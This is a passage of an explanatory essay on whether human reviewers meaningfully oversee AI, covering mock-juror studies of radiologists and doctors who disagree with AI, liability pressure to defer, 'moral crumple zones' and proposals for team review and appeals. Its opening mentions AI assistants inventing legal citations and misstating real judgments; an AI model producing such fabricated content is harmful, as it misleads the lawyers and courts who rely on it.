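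Even a reliable rate of invented citations in filings would not show how often lawyers catch them. That rate depends both on how often assistants invent citations and on how often lawyers miss them, and no database records the fake citations that lawyers delete before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". That may be true of invented citations, but it is weak evidence about subtler errors, such as a real judgment that the assistant summarises wrongly.

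### How liability can push reviewers to agree

Lawyers who trust an assistant too much risk fines, but doctors may face legal trouble for disagreeing with an AI system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge radiologists accused of malpractice.

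The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about AI. For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim together give these results:

| What the mock jurors were told | Sided with the patient |
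|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often the AI's all-clear is wrong | 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when AI had flagged the cancer. The small difference between having an AI that missed the bleed and having no AI could easily be due to chance, so the clearest effect is the penalty for contradicting an AI that was right.

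Jurors may have good reason to react this way, since a radiologist who dismisses an alert has had more warning than one who never received any. The strength of that warning depends on how often the alerts are false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those along with 98 scans without one. About 84% of its alerts are then false, so a radiologist has to reject most of them to avoid unnecessary tests. But a jury will hear about only one of the 18 correct alerts. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them the AI's error rate.

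A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan that AI has flagged can protect against a lawsuit by ordering another test, and the patient and insurer bear most of the cost. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI.

The same research group tested a possible remedy on 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading reduced the radiologist's legal risk but didn't help the patient. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses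 something.

In the heart-sound study, physicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's did not catch more of its errors. A hospital that adopts double reading for legal reasons should therefore check separately whether the practice catches more errors.

Jurors seem to favour agreement with AI in treatment decisions as well. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient then came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

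The case concerned a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
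| Standard | Other dose | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

US adults rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. German physicians gave the lowest rating to a doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. In that case, a doctor could defend either choice by pointing to the AI or to standard care.

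These ratings are based on a short written case, without the expert testimony and cross-examination of a trial. Tacconelli and colleagues collected them in 2023 and 2024, and even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale. Real cases are scarce. Richard Anderson, who runs a large US malpractice insurer, has seen almost no lawsuits about AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). He also warns that following AI advice that departs from standard care can put a doctor in legal jeopardy. Still, doctors may respond to what they fear from a jury long before courts have decided many cases.

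Pressure to agree with an AI makes reviewers catch fewer of its errors but also wrongly override fewer of its correct outputs, so it can lower or raise the final error rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of an AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct outputs, and fear of being sued halves both rates. The error rate after review then falls from 11.5% to about 8% if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but rises from 16% to 18% if the AI is wrong 20% of the time. In both cases, the reviewer's signature becomes weaker evidence that someone would have stopped a bad recommendation.

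### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Laux adds two Boeing crashes in which people first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down.

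Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers, who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

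The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants hospitals and insurers to answer for tools that they require doctors to use. Protecting doctors in this way would be fairer to those who had no way to verify the AI's inputs. But it could also remove a doctor's self-interested reason to check the AI's output, unless using a tool "as intended" includes checking it.

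Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues more broadly that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. For example, a government that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who receives a benefit can say that an official makes the final decision.

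Some evidence supports the second part of this argument. In-Mind reports that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a human is involved, partly because they assume they could ask the person for an explanation or change the person's mind. That confidence is misplaced if the person cannot explain the output or has no authority to change it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review its case. This is more demanding than Article 14, but a hospital could produce some of the evidence cheaply by planting errors and checking whether its analysts catch them.

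One reply is that a named person is useful even if they catch few errors. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture argues that having somebody accountable is central to relying on a business or service. If a bank refuses someone a loan, they need a person who can hear their side and reverse the decision.

Appeals also give a reviewer more to work with than routine approval does, because the reviewer hears from someone who knows the facts and has a reason to point out mistakes. Contested decisions are probably wrong more often than average, so checking them is more likely to be worth the time. But appeals help only people who learn of a decision and can tell that something is wrong with it. A losing supplier may complain about the pump report, while a patient who receives the worse pump may never know there was a choice. This reply is also a better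 argument for having someone hear appeals than for trusting a signature on every report.

In another reply, Banks (2026, *Humans-around-the-loop*) accepts that oversight by a single user is unreliable, and argues that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken those relationships. An analyst who gets a confident answer from an assistant may not ask a colleague, and so may miss the kind of disagreement that builds expertise. Under this approach, the pump analyst would discuss the recommendation with the nurses who use the pumps and report the assistant's mistakes to its developer.

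Banks presents a theory, and teams can fail too. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if they work independently. If both read only the assistant's summary, they may miss the same errors and together catch little more than half. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there. The AI Act requires a limited form of team review for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first adds little.

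Governments still treat human control as a central safeguard. On 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. If the agreement requires only that a person approve important decisions, a reviewer who never changes anything would satisfy it.
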